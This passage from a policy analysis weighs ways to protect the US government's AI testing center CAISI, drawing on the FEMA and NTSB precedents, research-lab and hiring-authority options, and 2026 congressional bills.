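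The law gave FEMA less protection in 2025. The Trump administration avoided the rules on the administrator's experience by leaving the job vacant and having a "senior official" perform its duties. The first, Cameron Hamilton, told a House subcommittee in May that eliminating FEMA would not be in the public's interest, and lost the post the next day. His successor, David Richardson, had no background in managing natural disasters. GAO found that FEMA's workforce fell from about 25,800 to 23,350 between January and June, a loss of more than 9%. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem also began requiring her approval for contracts and grants above $100,000, which gave her control over much of FEMA's daily work without transferring any of it out of the agency.

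The 2006 law forbids reducing FEMA's ability to do its job. Opponents could argue that these steps did so, but they had to go to court to enforce the law. A group of states sued over the cancellation of a grant program that helped communities prepare for disasters. A federal judge ruled for them in December 2025, about eight months after the cancellation. An AI testing unit that waited eight months for a ruling would miss at least one generation of models.

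The law has therefore protected FEMA better from transfers of functions than from vacancies, acting heads and spending approvals. Some of FEMA's supporters in Congress had concluded by then that it needed to leave the department. In September 2025 a House committee voted 57 to 3 for a bill to make it independent again.

### Separation and the National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents and publishes their probable causes. When it opened in 1967, it was attached to the Transportation Department, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the board sometimes had to criticize a regulator in its own department. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario. The board recommended changes to the door, but the FAA let the manufacturer make them voluntarily. In March 1974 another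 DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. It wrote in the act that an agency with the board's duties must be "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency". The board has five members who serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so legislators can see what it asked for before the president's budget officials change it.

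The board used this freedom after an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Less than six weeks later, it published an analysis of the FAA's own data showing more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years. The board called the helicopter route an "intolerable risk" and recommended closing it when certain runways were in use. The transportation secretary accepted the recommendation the same day. A team inside the department might have found the same problem, but the secretary could have decided when to publish it.

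Separation hasn't given the National Transportation Safety Board power over the agencies it criticizes. The board called for automatic systems to prevent train collisions for almost four decades before Congress required them in 2008. Separation also doesn't fully protect the board's members. The statute lets the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. Later that May, the Supreme Court let Trump's removals of members of two other boards with similar protection stand while those cases continued.

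An AI testing unit would gain less from separation than the NTSB did. The NTSB can subpoena evidence and take charge of wreckage, but a separate testing unit with no new powers would still need companies to volunteer their models and other agencies to share weapons secrets and grant clearances. Independence is also expensive for a small unit. If CAISI needed ten more lawyers, accountants and security officers, at the $350,000 per person that IFP assumed for its staff, they would cost $3.5 million a year, more than a third of its appropriation.

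### A laboratory or a foundation

Another option is to put the experts outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development center for the Commerce Department. The government would pay for the center, but an outside organization would run it and employ its staff, as Caltech does at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

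The laboratory's main attraction is pay. According to the proposal, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. The laboratory could also offer the freedom to do basic research and publish it, which companies often don't. A small version, with a few dozen researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As a comparison for a full version, the proposal cites Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

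Recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up after their first announcement. The laboratory would not replace CAISI, because federal rules require a sponsor with enough expertise to judge the center's work. If CAISI lost its experts, Commerce would struggle to judge whether the laboratory's tests were good.

An outside employer protects staff from civil service layoffs but leaves the sponsor in control of the money. The Institute for Defense Analyses runs centers of this type, and its contract with the Pentagon's weapons testers ended in the 2025 cuts. The Federation of American Scientists also acknowledges the risk that a sponsor will interfere in how the work is done. Experts on such laboratories believe that the best sponsors choose the research goals and let the laboratory choose the methods. But after criticism of its management, the Energy Department increased its oversight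 of its laboratories, which led to complaints of micromanagement.

The same proposal considers a foundation to support NIST, similar to the nonprofit that raises private money for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The foundation could pay for fellowships and bring in outside partners, but the federation doesn't expect it to provide technical capacity on the scale Commerce needs. It would also create a conflict of interest for a testing unit, because many of the most likely donors to AI research have a financial interest in the test results. The foundation could reduce this problem by refusing donations from companies whose models CAISI tests, though it would probably raise less money.

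### Special hiring authority

Congress can address the recruitment problem directly by giving an existing unit a special hiring authority, without moving the unit. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty" and that doing so would take more money, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

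Special hiring authority can take years to put into effect. In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security design its own hiring and pay system for cybersecurity experts, but the department did not launch it until November 2021. The law also put everyone hired this way on probation for three years, which can make them easier to dismiss. A new administration could therefore use the same authority both to bring in experts and to remove them.

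The number of people covered matters too. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill on CAISI, would let 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals earn up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. AISI has several times that many technical staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) estimates that a similar plan for 25 experts at Commerce's export control bureau would cost about $390,000 per expert each year in salaries, benefits and operating expenses.

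At that rate, CAISI's 15 experts would cost about $5.9 million a year, or 29% of the $20 million the House bill would authorize. The remaining $14 million or so could pay for roughly 40 other people at IFP's average cost, if the center spent nothing on computing or contracts. The authority would let CAISI keep a few leading scientists, but it wouldn't let the center hire a second or third expert in most specialties at competitive pay.

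Exempting an office from normal pay rules also doesn't protect its mission. The US Digital Service had flexible hiring for more than a decade and still lost at least half of its staff within weeks.

### The bill closest to protecting CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced further than the broader proposals. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for the meeting at which it approved the bill, would require the commerce secretary to establish the center within NIST. A later secretary would then need a new law to transfer the center formally to the White House or another department. The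 text would not stop the center's officials from taking informal instructions from the White House.

Its most useful clause may be the one that would give the director a place in any White House interagency process on AI policy and allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CAISI's tests had little influence on the June 2026 export controls, and this clause would at least have put CAISI's director in the discussions.

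The protection for the director is much weaker. The secretary would appoint the director through NIST's head, with no fixed term and no limit on removal. The bill would not have given Collin Burns, who lost the director's job after four days, a stronger claim to the position.

The director "may" publish evaluations but would have no duty to. Leaving the decision to the director is an improvement on the reported White House pause, but a secretary who can dismiss the director can influence that decision. The center would also need a company's consent to publish information the company had provided. The text is unclear about whether this includes the results of tests on a model the company supplied. If it does, a company could block an unfavorable report.

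The bill doesn't transfer CAISI's current staff, agreements or equipment to the center it would establish. That may cause little trouble, because both would be in NIST and officials could treat them as the same unit, but the omission would matter more in a real merger. When Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator, in 2010, it protected the staff who moved to other regulators from layoffs and cuts in basic pay for 30 months. Such a clause gives experts time to find out what the new organization is like, though it can't make them stay.

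The secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and any staffing gaps. Outsiders could then track the center's capacity, though the secretary would have a reason to describe it favorably. The report would not have to list the evaluations the center had carried out.

The entire section of law would expire after five years. Congress could then revise it to suit new kinds of models, but an expert recruited in the fourth year might have to decide whether to stay before knowing whether the center would continue.

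CAISI could eventually move out of NIST. Transformer reported that the bill calls for a study of a move, and that some lawmakers had discussed the Energy, Defense and State departments as possible hosts. The substitute text only allows the secretary to conduct a study, which would cover moving the center to another part of Commerce or making it a separate agency there. Commerce's purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in a leading industry's products. Energy has supercomputers and national security laboratories, so it would be a better technical fit than State.

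### Broader designs

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a more ambitious design in the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026. The draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private auditors who check AI companies. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would give most of the similar duties to a new under secretary for AI security.

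| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Stays in NIST, in law for five years | Leaves NIST but stays in Commerce | Not mentioned |
| Who appoints the head | Commerce secretary, through NIST's head | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary appoints the new under secretary |
| Money authorized | $20 million a year | $100 million a year for three years | None |
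| Special hiring | Up to 15 people | Experts paid above the normal federal scale | None |

IFP estimates that $20 million would not pay for even a limited center, while $100 million would more than cover the AI Action Plan. FedScoop reported that Obernolte believes CAISI needs close to $100 million, although he withdrew an amendment to put that figure in the smaller bill. In either case, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

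The draft's attempt to block state AI laws probably ended CAISI's best chance of a large budget. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) described both that provision and the plan to codify the center. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but concluded that blocking state laws would make it harmful overall. According to Transformer, too few Democrats could accept the provision for the draft to advance. A separate bill to protect a testing unit is easier to pass but likely to provide less money.

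Senator Todd Young's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, introduced in February 2026, would also establish the center in law within NIST. It would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035, set rules for temporary fellows from outside government and require outside audits, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial site that summarizes bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explained that the draft of that act uses some of the text of Young's bill, including the provision for a director appointed by the commerce secretary.

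A separate House bill, H.R. 8516, would have NIST's director establish the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the bill text on BillSponsor. The center could therefore exist in law without money to operate.

None of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

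### A new regulator beside CAISI

The proposals that have attracted most attention since November would regulate AI companies rather than only test their models. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, three of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
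- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organizations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It gives CAISI by name the power to make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

The sponsors' announcement of the draft bill, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises civil penalties and emergency powers but doesn't mention staff, funding or how the government could remove the head of the evaluators. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, which would give the Commerce Department some time to hire.

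The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a regulator could weaken CAISI by accident. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill created the under secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. That official would have had 180 days to write several sets of rules, with no dedicated funding or hiring authority. The essay also reports that Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, had recently left.

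An under secretary in that position would probably look for experts in the same department first. The commerce secretary could lend CAISI's engineers to the new office for a few months and later make the arrangement permanent. CAISI would still exist, but its capacity would have moved to the regulator. If the regulator needed access to unreleased models from the same companies, it might also take over CAISI's agreements with them. A bill could prevent this by giving the regulator its own money and staff, or it could make CAISI the core of the new agency and specify who would move.

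The second choice has some merit. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test them. It also argues that because there are only about five leading AI companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

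A regulator that tests models also has to judge the effects of its own rules. Congress removed a similar conflict when it separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department. Companies might also become less open with testers who could fine them. The AI Security and Innovation Act is meant to preserve that openness by barring governments from regulating companies based on what the companies tell CAISI, a rule that would be hard to keep if CAISI became the regulator.

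CAISI could in principle move to an even larger host. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September on a proposal for a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Such a department would be an obvious place to put CAISI, which would then have both a new host and a new mission in the department's first year.

### Objections to protecting a unit

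A protected unit can become isolated. Officials who can't direct its work have less reason to invite its head to meetings or share plans with it, and its experts may lose touch with the decisions their tests should inform. This is a serious problem for AI testers, whose most valuable results concern models that companies plan to release within weeks. A right to attend meetings doesn't help if officials hold the important discussions elsewhere.

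Protection can also preserve a bad arrangement. The 2006 law prevents a homeland security secretary from taking functions away from FEMA even where another part of the department would perform them better. Congress could write a similar clause for CAISI and later discover that biological testing belonged with the Energy Department's laboratories. An expiry date would limit this risk, but it would make the unit's future uncertain whenever the protection came up for renewal. A requirement to notify Congress some months before a move would be more flexible, although a secretary could wait out the notice period.

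The accountability objection is harder to answer. Voters can remove a president or a government, but not a tester with a fixed term. An overcautious tester could keep a useful model off the market, and a careless one could reassure the public about a dangerous model. Ministers reasonably want the power to replace someone who does the job badly.

The NTSB's powers suggest a compromise: its members have unusual freedom over their findings but can't order anyone to act on them. When the board makes a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. This leaves the decision with elected officials but prevents them from quietly ignoring the finding. The AI Security and Innovation Act has no equivalent requirement, so if CAISI's director warned the National Security Council about a model, nobody there would have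 to respond.
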